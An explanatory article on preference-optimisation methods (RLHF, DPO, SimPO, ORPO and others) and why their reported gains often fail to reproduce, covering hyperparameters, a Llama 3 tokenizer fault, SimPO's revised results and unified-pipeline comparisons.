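# Reproducibility of preference optimisation results and the benchmarks meant to improve it

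## Preference optimisation and what it means to replicate a result

Preference optimisation trains a language model on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one answer as better. It is one of the main techniques in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Developers use it to make models more helpful, discourage harmful answers and shape tone. An early form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known through ChatGPT. A simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), followed in May 2023, and researchers have since published many variants, usually with experiments in which the new method beats an older one. Many of these advantages shrink, disappear or reverse when someone changes the data, the model, the settings or the test.

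### The RLHF pipeline

Pretraining teaches a language model only to continue text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about executive orders, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers usually address this first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model's weights to make those answers more probable. The model then answers questions in the expected format, but SFT provides only answers to imitate and no information about what a worse answer looks like.

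A preference dataset holds two answers for each prompt x, a preferred one, y⁺, and a rejected one, y⁻. Human labellers made the early datasets, but most of the popular current ones follow the UltraFeedback dataset and take their labels from a strong language model.

RLHF turns these choices into a training signal through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score, or reward, r, and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two scores:

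P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time; a lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these probabilities. The model simplifies how people choose. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of the methods, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out that real preferences sometimes form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), which no set of scores can represent. They also note that annotators differ, and that pairs alone are not enough to recover the different preferences behind the labels.

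The next step is to train a reward model, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number per answer. Training minimises −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), which is small when the preferred answer scores well above the rejected one.

In the last stage the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to score higher. In early RLHF that algorithm was usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO). There is a danger here, because the reward model is accurate only on text that resembles what it saw in training, and a language model that moves far enough away will find answers the reward model overrates. So developers subtract a penalty for moving. The objective is to maximise the average, over answers y that the model itself generates, of

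r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT. The average of the log term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The hyperparameter beta (β) controls how strongly training penalises this divergence. The larger beta is, the closer the model stays to the reference model and the less influence the reward has.

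### DPO's shortcut

Running this pipeline means training more than one model and generating text throughout the final stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to pursue the same objective without a separate reward model and without generating anything during training. They start from a known result, that the penalised objective has an exact solution:

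π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

In words, the ideal model is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add to one. It runs over every possible answer, which makes it hopelessly expensive to compute. Solving the equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

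The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and log Z(x) is identical in both, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of the human choice that contains nothing except the language model and its reference. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the dataset:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

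Suppose beta is 0.1 and, partway through training, the log-ratio for the preferred answer in one pair is +2, so the model gives that answer about 7.4 times the probability the reference model did. The log-ratio for the rejected answer is −3, so its probability is about a twentieth of what it was under the reference model. The difference is 5, and multiplying by beta gives a margin of 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.62, the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. The loss was 0.69 at the start of training, when both log-ratios were 0, so the model has improved on this pair.

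If beta had been 0.5 in this example, the same model would have had a margin of 2.5 and a loss of about 0.08, so training losses from runs with different betas are not comparable. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same loss as +2 and −3, even though the preferred answer would be less probable than before training. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so training can widen the gap while both probabilities fall, as Lambert warns in *Lecture 6* of the course that accompanies the textbook.

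### What a six-point gain depends on

Most DPO variants change the loss but keep the rest of the training recipe, and a typical paper reports how many points the new method gains over DPO. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) is a good example, partly because it describes its set-up in unusual detail. The method drops the reference model and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token. The abstract reports a gain over DPO of up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers.

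The words "up to" deserve attention. The paper has four training settings and several measures. For the two settings that start from Mistral-7B, a small open model, the results were these:

| Setting | Measure | DPO | SimPO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate (%) | 15.1 | 21.5 | 6.4 |
| Mistral-Base | AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate (%) | 12.5 | 20.8 | 8.3 |
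| Mistral-Base | Arena-Hard win rate (%) | 10.4 | 16.6 | 6.2 |
| Mistral-Base | MT-Bench, GPT-4 as judge (1 to 10) | 7.3 | 7.3 | 0 |
| Mistral-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate (%) | 26.8 | 32.1 | 5.3 |
| Mistral-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate (%) | 24.9 | 34.8 | 9.9 |
| Mistral-Instruct | Arena-Hard win rate (%) | 16.3 | 21.0 | 4.7 |
| Mistral-Instruct | MT-Bench, GPT-4 as judge (1 to 10) | 7.6 | 7.6 | 0 |

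SimPO scores at least as high as DPO in every comparison in this table, which is some evidence in its favour. But its lead ranges from zero to almost ten points depending on the measure, and another variant, CPO, beat them both on Arena-Hard in the Instruct setting with a score of 22.6.

The two settings differ in more than the starting model. For Mistral-Base, Meng and colleagues ran SFT themselves on a public dataset, UltraChat-200k, and then used the UltraFeedback pairs unchanged. For Mistral-Instruct, they took a model that its developer had already tuned using a procedure that has not been fully disclosed. They then made new preference pairs by generating five answers per prompt with that model and using a small ranking model to choose the best and the worst. So nobody can tell whether the starting model, the SFT data or the preference data caused the gap to change from 6.4 points to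 5.3.

A preference optimisation paper is mainly about its loss, but every loss also needs a learning rate and a beta, which have to be tuned separately for each method. Beta means different things in different methods. In DPO it multiplies a log-ratio summed over the whole answer, while in SimPO it multiplies a per-token average, so the recommended SimPO values of 2.0 to 2.5 have no direct counterpart in DPO. SimPO also has a second hyperparameter, a target margin. A method whose hyperparameters are searched carefully will tend to beat one run with defaults, even if its loss is no better. Too little tuning can also hurt the method a paper proposes. In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues barely tuned DPO's beta and said that their results might understate its performance. The learning rate matters as much. Lambert recalls that DPO caught on only after a delay, while people worked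 out that it needs surprisingly low learning rates.

Results also depend on the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. Lambert advises running several seeds on the best few settings, because a developer trains a final model only once and may benefit from a lucky seed. This is sensible for someone who wants a strong model, but it can mislead a comparison of methods, because the best of many runs with method A may beat a single run with DPO by luck.

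Finally, the finished models must produce answers, which are then compared. Decoding settings govern how a model picks its words. The best known is temperature, where 0 means always taking the most probable next word and higher values allow more variety. When Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO and PPO on summarising Reddit posts, the gap between them depended on temperature. At temperature 0, the win rate against human-written summaries was about 61% for DPO and 57% for PPO. At high temperatures, PPO could fall to the level of the untuned model, while DPO held up better.

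The instructions to the judge can matter even more, because they can change which system wins. In the same paper, GPT-4 compared DPO summaries with PPO summaries under two prompts. DPO won 47% of comparisons when the prompt asked only which summary better covered the important points, and 54% when it also asked which was more concise. Human raters preferred DPO in 58% of comparisons.

Stated in full, the six-point claim is therefore roughly that SimPO's win rate, corrected for length, was 6.4 percentage points higher than DPO's when GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers to 805 prompts with its own. The claim applies to models trained on UltraFeedback with particular learning rates, betas and seeds, starting from Mistral-7B after SFT on UltraChat-200k. The short version, that SimPO beats DPO, is much broader than what anyone measured.

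### Reproduction, replication and generalisation

How to check such a claim depends on whether it concerns reproducibility, replicability or generalisability. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), requested by the US Congress, defines reproducibility as consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as consistent results across studies that address the same question, each with its own data, and generalisability as the extent to which a result holds in contexts that differ from the original.

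*New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) records that ACM, the main professional society for computing, swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" that year to match the rest of science. ACM now calls a result "reproduced" when another team gets it with the original authors' materials, and "replicated" when the other team builds its materials independently. Computer scientists long used the two words the other way round, so older papers in the field may mean the reverse.

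Reproducing the SimPO result would mean using the code that Meng and colleagues released, training on the same data with the same settings, and looking for scores near 21.5 and 15.1. The scores should not be expected to match exactly, since Lambert notes that even batch size and the way the software splits a model across chips can shift an evaluation. Matching scores could also leave errors undetected. As the National Academies observe, an undetected error in the code will produce the same wrong answer the second time. Similarly, if a baseline is under-tuned, rerunning the scripts will reproduce the gap even though poor tuning caused it.

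Replication tests the claim itself in a new run or setting, with another model, dataset or implementation. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) compared DPO with rivals including SimPO in one common pipeline, trying at least six betas and four learning rates in each scenario. They found that the advantages reported in earlier papers "often disappear", and that after tuning every method did about as well as DPO or worse. One failed replication does not refute a claim, because the new setting may differ in some way that matters, but it does shift the burden of proof to anyone who states the claim without the conditions under which it was found.

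Generalisation is the extent to which a finding holds beyond its original setting. Rafailov and colleagues took the models they had trained to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. At temperature 0, DPO's win rate against the reference summaries was 36% and PPO's was 26%, down from 61% and 57% on Reddit. DPO's lead carried over to the new texts and widened, although both methods performed much worse. In practice, a replication on a new model or dataset often tests generalisation as well, so a failure may mean either that the original finding was false or that it holds only in its original setting.

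### Optimisers, and the cost of a false ranking

In this literature, "optimiser" can mean the preference algorithm, as when Lambert calls DPO one of the "interchangeable optimizers" in modern training, or the gradient method, such as AdamW, which uses the slope of the loss to make small changes to the model's weights. A DPO run involves both. The gradient method can matter for replication. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026), which reformulates the DPO objective, cautions that training on two objectives with the same ideal solution can still follow different paths under different gradient methods and implementations. Most disputes about what works, however, concern the preference algorithm.

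These disputes matter in practice because developers choose methods by their ranking and then build on that choice. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) compared DPO with four alternatives in preliminary experiments on two Amazon review generation tasks, found no consistent improvement, and used standard DPO from then on. This was a reasonable and common kind of decision, but if the preliminary ranking had been an accident of tuning or seed, it would have affected every later experiment. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports that researchers also generally reuse DPO configurations across related models, although the best configuration does not reliably transfer between model sizes or preference datasets.

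False rankings affect more than leaderboards, because developers use the same kind of training to make models harmless as well as helpful. A method with an undeserved reputation can displace a better one in harmlessness training, and chat benchmarks may not reveal this. False rankings also misdirect research effort. Researchers have produced more than twenty variants of the DPO loss, but *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) estimates that changing the loss makes a difference of about 1 percentage point, compared with about 10 for the broader choice of training approach and about 50 for model size.

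## Reproducing a published result from its paper and code

SimPO released its code, trained models and preference data, and the paper was then updated in July and September 2024 as users of these materials raised questions and complaints. The updates show in some detail what it takes to reproduce a published score.

Meng and colleagues claimed that SimPO's largest leads over DPO were 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical prompts. The first figure came from Mistral-Base. The second came from Llama-3-Base, an 8-billion-parameter Meta model that they put through the same SFT, but SimPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2 with that model was only 3.8 points. On Llama-3-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned for chat, the leads were 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.2 on Arena-Hard. Someone who retrained Llama-3-Instruct and found a one-point lead on Arena-Hard would have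 reproduced the result, even though the abstract might have led them to expect far more.

### Four settings and some later advice

SimPO's loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ( (β / |y⁺|) · log π(y⁺|x) − (β / |y⁻|) · log π(y⁻|x) − γ )

Here |y| is the length of an answer in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and gamma (γ) is the target margin. Dividing gamma by beta gives the gap in average log-probability at which the loss treats a pair as a coin toss. Meng and colleagues used different values for each model:

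| Setting | Beta | Gamma | Gamma / beta | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Llama-3-Instruct, July 2024 update | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

At a ratio of 0.80, a typical token of the preferred answer must be about 2.2 times as probable as a typical token of the rejected one for the modelled preference probability to reach 50%. At 0.12, it must be 1.13 times as probable. The two Mistral settings therefore require quite different probability gaps, even though they use models of the same size and prompts from the same dataset.

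These values would be hard to guess from the general advice. In the body of the paper, Meng and colleagues recommend a gamma between 0.5 and 1.5, but they used values outside that range for both Mistral models. In notes later added to the code repository, they suggested setting gamma to 0.25, 0.3 or 0.4 times beta, which doesn't match any of the four original settings either. They also passed on a suggestion from researchers at Meta that a much larger beta, such as 10, could work better, and the July update used 10.

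The team called the learning rate the most critical setting. It warned that a rate of 10⁻⁵ can make a model produce incoherent text or repeat itself. That is ten times the highest rate in the table but only half the rate Meng and colleagues used for SFT, so reusing the SFT rate for preference optimisation could ruin the model.

The tuning advice came after the code. An earlier copy of the repository from Princeton NLP, the research group that released the code, has the same score table and training commands but no tuning advice.

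### The Llama 3 tokenizer fault

Even with the right settings, a small change in other people's software could alter the scores. The fault lay in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens and replaces each one with a number. Llama 3 expects a prompt to begin with a beginning-of-sequence token, number 128000, which marks the start of the text. The prompt could end up with two of them in the following way:

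1. Chat software wraps the user's question in a template that labels who is speaking. Llama 3's template also writes the beginning-of-sequence token at the front.
2. The tokenizer converts the whole text into numbers. The original version added no such token of its own, so the model received one.
3. pcuenq, in *Update post-processor to add bos*, changed the tokenizer so that it added the token automatically. pcuenq, who works for Hugging Face, the site that hosts the model files, made the same change to the 70-billion-parameter version on 23 April 2024.
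4. Software that filled in the template first and ran the tokenizer afterwards now supplied the token twice, once from each step.

One user reported that fine-tuning the base model without the token had failed, with a high loss and an infinite gradient, and that the change fixed this.

The doubled BOS token was easy to miss because it depended on how the code applied the template and tokenizer. In *two BOS token id is right?*, a discussion of a later Llama model, hpsun found the BOS token's ID, 128000, in both of the first two positions. Someone replied, "I cannot reproduce." Code in the same thread that applies the template and tokenizer in a single call produces only one BOS token.

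The SimPO team ran into the problem with vLLM, a program for running language models quickly, and warned that the extra beginning-of-sequence token could affect evaluation results. It advised people evaluating Llama 3 models with its templates to use the older tokenizer and check that the prompt contained only one such token. It did not estimate the effect in points. The released SimPO models came with the old tokenizer, so a researcher who compared one of them with a DPO model trained with the new tokenizer might unknowingly give the two models slightly different prompts, which could bias the comparison.

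A tokenizer can also omit the beginning-of-sequence token, as ZhaofengWu found with another group's Llama 3 model in *Missing BOS token in tokenized text*. The right number of these tokens depends on how the developers trained the model.

### From 44.7 to 72.4

SimPO's best score on AlpacaEval 2 rose by almost 28 points between the first version of the paper and the last. The loss function stayed the same throughout. These are the length-controlled win rates behind each figure, in per cent:

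| Version | Starting model | Source of preference labels | Before training | DPO | SimPO | SimPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PairRM | 26.0 | 40.3 | 44.7 | 4.4 |
| 7 July 2024 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | ArmoRM | 26.0 | 48.2 | 53.7 | 5.5 |
| 16 September 2024 | Gemma-2-9B-it | ArmoRM | 51.1 | 67.8 | 72.4 | 4.6 |

PairRM, a small ranking model, labelled the pairs for SimPO's first version. In July Meng and colleagues replaced it with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, and SimPO's score rose from 44.7 to 53.7. They also raised beta and gamma, so SimPO's scores alone cannot show how much of the gain came from the new labels. But DPO gained 7.9 points with the same labels, which suggests that they account for most of SimPO's 9.0-point gain.

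Meng and colleagues observed that the better labels also made the choice of method matter less. DPO and SimPO now tied at 47.5% before correction for length, and SimPO kept its lead after correction because its answers were about 11% shorter. On Arena-Hard, another variant, IPO, scored 36.6 to SimPO's 36.5.

The jump to 72.4 came with a different starting model, Google's Gemma-2-9B-it, which scored 51.1 before this training. SimPO added 21.3 points to that score, less than the 27.7 points it had added to Llama in July. Meng and colleagues give 72.4 as their top result in the conference proceedings abstract, but they left the gains over DPO at the original "up to 6.4" and "up to 7.5". A reader who saw only the top scores could easily credit the method with progress that came from Gemma and ArmoRM.

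After the Llama models came out, users told Meng and colleagues that the models had become worse at mathematics and general knowledge, which the chat benchmarks had not shown. The team then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct at three learning rates. The released model, trained at 10⁻⁶, had the 53.7% win rate, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had fallen from 78.5 to 57.4. At half that learning rate, the mathematics score was 77.0 and the win rate 44.6%. The 53.7% win rate therefore reflects a choice, perhaps unwitting, about how much mathematical ability to give up. With Gemma, by contrast, three learning rates gave win rates between 71.0% and 72.4% with little or no loss in mathematics.

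On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two models, the Gemma model ranked 25th, up from 36th for the original Gemma, and first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. This is good evidence that the training improved the model, but little evidence that SimPO is better than DPO, since the team submitted only its best SimPO model. On Arena-Hard, that model scored 59.1 and the DPO version of Gemma scored 58.9. The other two SimPO versions did not beat the DPO version.

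### Rebuilding OpenAI's summarisation experiment

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI used RLHF to train language models to summarise Reddit posts, and found that larger models produced better summaries. They released data, code and a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters. It still took about four years for an outside group, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), to reproduce the trend openly by rebuilding the whole pipeline. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* lists 25 details that they had to get right or work out.

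This was partly a replication by the National Academies' definitions. Huang and colleagues kept OpenAI's data but wrote new code and used a different family of models, Pythia, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. OpenAI had tuned hyperparameters separately at each stage, whereas Huang and colleagues used one learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁶, for SFT, the reward model and PPO at every size. They repeated the training with four seeds.

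Several of the most important details concern how a summary ends. Training software processes texts in batches and extends the shorter ones to equal length with padding tokens, which the loss ignores. Programmers often use the end-of-text token as padding, but then the loss also ignores the real end-of-text token, and the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues avoided this by using a separate padding token.

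The reward model makes summaries that never end a more serious problem, because it learns to score a summary only at the end-of-text token and has no meaningful score for one without it. Huang and colleagues inferred how OpenAI had probably handled this from the code and from the released model, which always stopped within 48 tokens. The program generates a fixed number of tokens, cuts the text at the first end-of-text token, and gives a score of −1 to any summary that lacks one. The reward model's scores are shifted so that the human-written summaries average zero, which makes −1 a penalty.

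Another detail, specific to PPO, is whether to use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. PPO limits each update by comparing the probability of a token under the current model with its probability under the model that generated the text. Before the first update these are the same model, so the ratio of the two probabilities should be exactly 1. With dropout on, two passes over the same text give different probabilities, so the ratio strays from 1 and the KL penalty becomes unreliable. Huang and colleagues turned dropout off.

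They also found a discrepancy between OpenAI's paper and its code. The reward model's final layer starts with random weights. For a model of width d, the paper gives their distribution as N(0, 1/(d+1)), while the code uses a standard deviation of 1/√(d+1). Huang and colleagues call this a typo. The printed formula is correct if its second number is the variance, but a reader without the code could take it for the standard deviation and, at a width of 2,048, start with weights about 45 times too small.

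Some details mattered less. Padding on the left rather than the right changed the largest reward model's average score by about 0.0005. For many items on the list, Huang and colleagues argue from how the algorithm works rather than from an experiment. They did test reward whitening, which divides the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. Whitening led to shorter summaries and a lower win rate, but summaries of similar length did about equally well with or without it.

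The reproduction found the same main trend, with larger models performing better. The reward models matched held-out human choices 62.8% of the time at 1 billion parameters, 66.9% at 2.8 billion and 68.9% at 6.9 billion, with a standard deviation across seeds of at most 0.4 points. After PPO, GPT-3.5 chose the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries over the human-written ones in nearly 80% of comparisons. The two larger sizes also beat OpenAI's released model. Length explains part of the win rates, since PPO produced longer summaries than SFT and GPT-3.5 tended to choose longer ones, but PPO remained ahead when Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length.

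The smallest models were much less dependable. Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs drifted far from the reference model, with KL divergences of about 50 and 85. These runs scored higher than the others on the measure that PPO maximises, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time, and the text had degenerated into long strings of words without spaces. The 1-billion-parameter reward model had agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, worse than chance, so PPO was optimising a poor reward signal. With a single lucky seed, Huang and colleagues might have reported that the recipe worked at every size.

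They also trained DPO models on the same pairs and found that these predicted the human choices less accurately than the reward models did, at all three sizes and with all four seeds. They used the same learning rate for DPO as for everything else, which was three times the highest rate that Meng and colleagues tried for DPO, though on different models. The result may therefore depend on the learning rate, even though it was consistent across seeds.

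### DPO's first months, and the limits of released code

DPO appeared in May 2023, when many groups were struggling to build open versions of RLHF and most supposedly aligned models had gone through SFT alone. Its loss takes only a few lines of code, as Lambert shows in his lecture, but it took until about the autumn for people to find data and settings that made it work well. Two open chat models, Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, then set off a wave of research on the method. A group that tried DPO that summer and failed would have had good reason to suspect its data and settings rather than the equation, which was correct.

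Zephyr's recipe became a common starting point. Meng and colleagues followed it for their two Base settings and built their code on the *alignment-handbook* repository. Princeton NLP's collection includes the July 2024 models for SimPO, DPO and five other methods (IPO, CPO, KTO, ORPO and R-DPO), along with the preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM. Anyone can retest these models without the training that a recipe requires, or train a new method on the same pairs. Users discovered the loss in mathematics through this kind of access.

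Code and models are less useful for showing that a comparison was fair. Meng and colleagues warned that earlier papers may have tuned their baselines too little. They searched four learning rates for every method and used DPO to choose the sampling temperature for the Llama 3 models. But they also searched two values of beta and six of gamma for SimPO, and only three values of beta for DPO. A full grid would have 48 combinations for SimPO and 12 for DPO. The paper lists the chosen values for SimPO but only the search ranges for DPO, so anyone retraining the DPO baseline from the paper has to repeat the search. Their version of KTO, another baseline, also used a different gradient method from the original.

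A reproduction does not always have a clear number to match. For Llama-3-Base, the main results give CPO a length-controlled win rate of 10.8% and RRHF, an older method, 12.1%, but the detailed results in an appendix give 12.3% and 10.8%. The raw win rates differ in the same way, so some rows may have been misaligned. The scores for DPO and SimPO are the same in both tables, so the headline claim is unaffected, but anyone checking CPO would need to know which table is correct.

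Rerunning the code also does not explain why one method scored higher. After readers asked whether SimPO's components would help DPO, Meng and colleagues added length normalisation to the DPO loss, dividing each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens. On Mistral-Base, this raised DPO from 15.1% to 21.0%, close to SimPO's 21.5%. Length normalisation could therefore account for most of SimPO's 6.4-point lead over DPO on this dataset, where Meng and colleagues found a strong length bias. On Mistral-Instruct, where the preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths, the same change lowered DPO from 26.8% to 21.7%.

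## Comparing DPO variants in one training pipeline

SimPO drops DPO's reference model, divides the reward by answer length and adds a target margin. Most DPO variants also make several changes, and each comes with its own data and settings, so readers can rarely tell which change produced a published lead. Two studies from 2026 tried to isolate the effect of the loss by training many methods on the same models and data with the same code. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned eight methods and found that the variants closest to DPO scored about the same as DPO, while a group of losses with a different structure fell behind at some model sizes. Xiaoyi Li, in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared 20 methods at one size and up to eight at four sizes. None significantly beat DPO, and SimPO went from worst to best as the models grew. The findings about SimPO are doubtful because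 Li trained it with settings far from those its designers used.

### What IPO, SimPO and ORPO change

DPO's loss is −log σ(βΔ), where Δ is the preferred answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's. The loss never reaches zero, so increasing Δ always lowers it, even on a pair the model already ranks correctly.

IPO (identity preference optimisation) uses a squared error instead:

loss = (Δ − 1/(2β))²

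IPO sets a target gap of 1/(2β) and penalises overshooting it as much as falling short by the same amount. With Δ at 5 and β at 0.1, as in the earlier DPO example, the loss is zero, and widening the gap to 7 would raise it to 4.

SimPO's loss is −log σ( β · [a(y⁺) − a(y⁻)] − γ ), where a(y) is an answer's average log-probability per token and γ is the margin. When Meng and colleagues removed the division by length on Mistral-Base, SimPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. Removing only the margin lowered it to 16.8%. On Mistral-Instruct, removing the margin lowered the win rate by only 1.2 points.

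ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) merges SFT and preference optimisation into a single stage. If p(y) = exp(a(y)), which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, its loss is

loss = −log p(y⁺) − λ · log σ( log[ p(y⁺) / (1 − p(y⁺)) ] − log[ p(y⁻) / (1 − p(y⁻)) ] )

The first term of the ORPO loss is the SFT loss on the preferred answer. The second compares the odds of the two answers, and lambda (λ) sets its weight. When p is 0.5 for the preferred answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, and the modelled chance of choosing the preferred answer is 1/(1 + 0.67), or 60%. ORPO needs no reference model, and its original form has no beta.

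### ORPO after a separate SFT stage

ORPO is hard to compare fairly with DPO because ORPO starts from a model that has only been pretrained, while DPO starts after SFT. In an earlier comparison, *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2025) varied the starting point. They tested DPO and several variants on 13 benchmarks with SFT, without it, and from an instruction-tuned model. But they kept beta fixed and left ORPO out, as Gorbatovski and colleagues point out.

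Gorbatovski and colleagues ran ORPO in three ways on Llama 3.1 8B, with UltraFeedback as the source of both the SFT answers and the preference pairs. DPO went through the same pipeline:

| Starting model | Loss | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | ORPO, both terms | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| After SFT | ORPO, both terms | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| After SFT | ORPO, preference term only | 24.1 | 15.3 |
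| After SFT | DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

ORPO gained 9.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and matched DPO when it started from the SFT model and dropped its own SFT term. When it started from the SFT model but kept that term, it scored only 13.4. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that the term is redundant because ORPO's preference term already raises the probability of the preferred answer. The learning rates also differed between rows, but each row shows the best result from its own search.

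This may explain ORPO's weak showing in the SimPO paper. Meng and colleagues started ORPO from the same SFT models as the other methods, which they considered fairer, but the loss they list for it still includes the SFT term. On Llama-3-Base, ORPO scored 12.2 to DPO's 18.2, a gap similar to the one in the second row of the table. Once the SFT term was removed, ORPO's odds-based comparison did as well on quality as DPO's log-ratios. Removing half of the loss arguably makes it a different method, though, and gives up the original's aim of saving a training stage.

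Gorbatovski and colleagues next multiplied the difference in log-odds in ORPO by beta. They also added beta to ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning), a related method whose original preference term is −log p(y⁺) − log(1 − p(y⁻)). Leaving beta out is the same as setting it to 1. A larger beta makes the training signal from a pair fade sooner once the model ranks the pair correctly.

With the 8-billion-parameter model, tuning beta raised ORPO's score on AlpacaEval 2 by 3.5 points and ASFT's by 8.3. On Reddit summaries with Llama 3.2 3B, the gains were 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 for ASFT. Most of the original ASFT's deficit against a tuned DPO on those summaries arose because ASFT lacked beta, so a direct comparison of the two would have suggested that ASFT hardly worked.

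### Pairwise and pointwise losses

ORPO and ASFT use the same odds but combine them differently. ORPO's preference term is pairwise: it depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. ASFT is pointwise, with one term that rewards a high score for the preferred answer and another that rewards a low score for the rejected one. Gorbatovski and colleagues classed DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO as pairwise, and APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT as pointwise. Cal-DPO does not fit neatly into either group, because its loss contains a pairwise term as well as separate targets for the two answers.

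All eight methods started from the same SFT model, trained on UltraChat, and then learned from UltraFeedback. For the Llama models and Mistral, the whole project took about 651 GPU-days. Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained the methods on mathematics with Qwen 2.5 models, where a program can check the answers and no LLM judge is needed. These were the best scores after tuning, in per cent:

| Method | Type | Llama 3B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen 7B, maths | Qwen 14B, maths |
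|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
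| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

At 8 billion parameters, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one, and the group averages on AlpacaEval 2 differed by 5.1 points. The same split appeared with Mistral 7B on both chat benchmarks. At 3 billion parameters, the averages differed by only half a point. On Reddit summaries, also at 3 billion, seven of the eight methods won more than 90% of comparisons, and the best was a pointwise method, APO-Zero.

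Within the pairwise group, the choice of method mattered much less. Using each method's best configuration, the four methods scored within 1.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 at 8 billion parameters, with DPO lowest and ORPO highest. When each method's three best configurations are averaged, ORPO is lowest, at 25.7 to DPO's 26.2. SimPO led DPO by 0.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.5 on Arena-Hard. Meng and colleagues had reported leads of 3.8 and 7.5 for the previous Llama model with the same two datasets.

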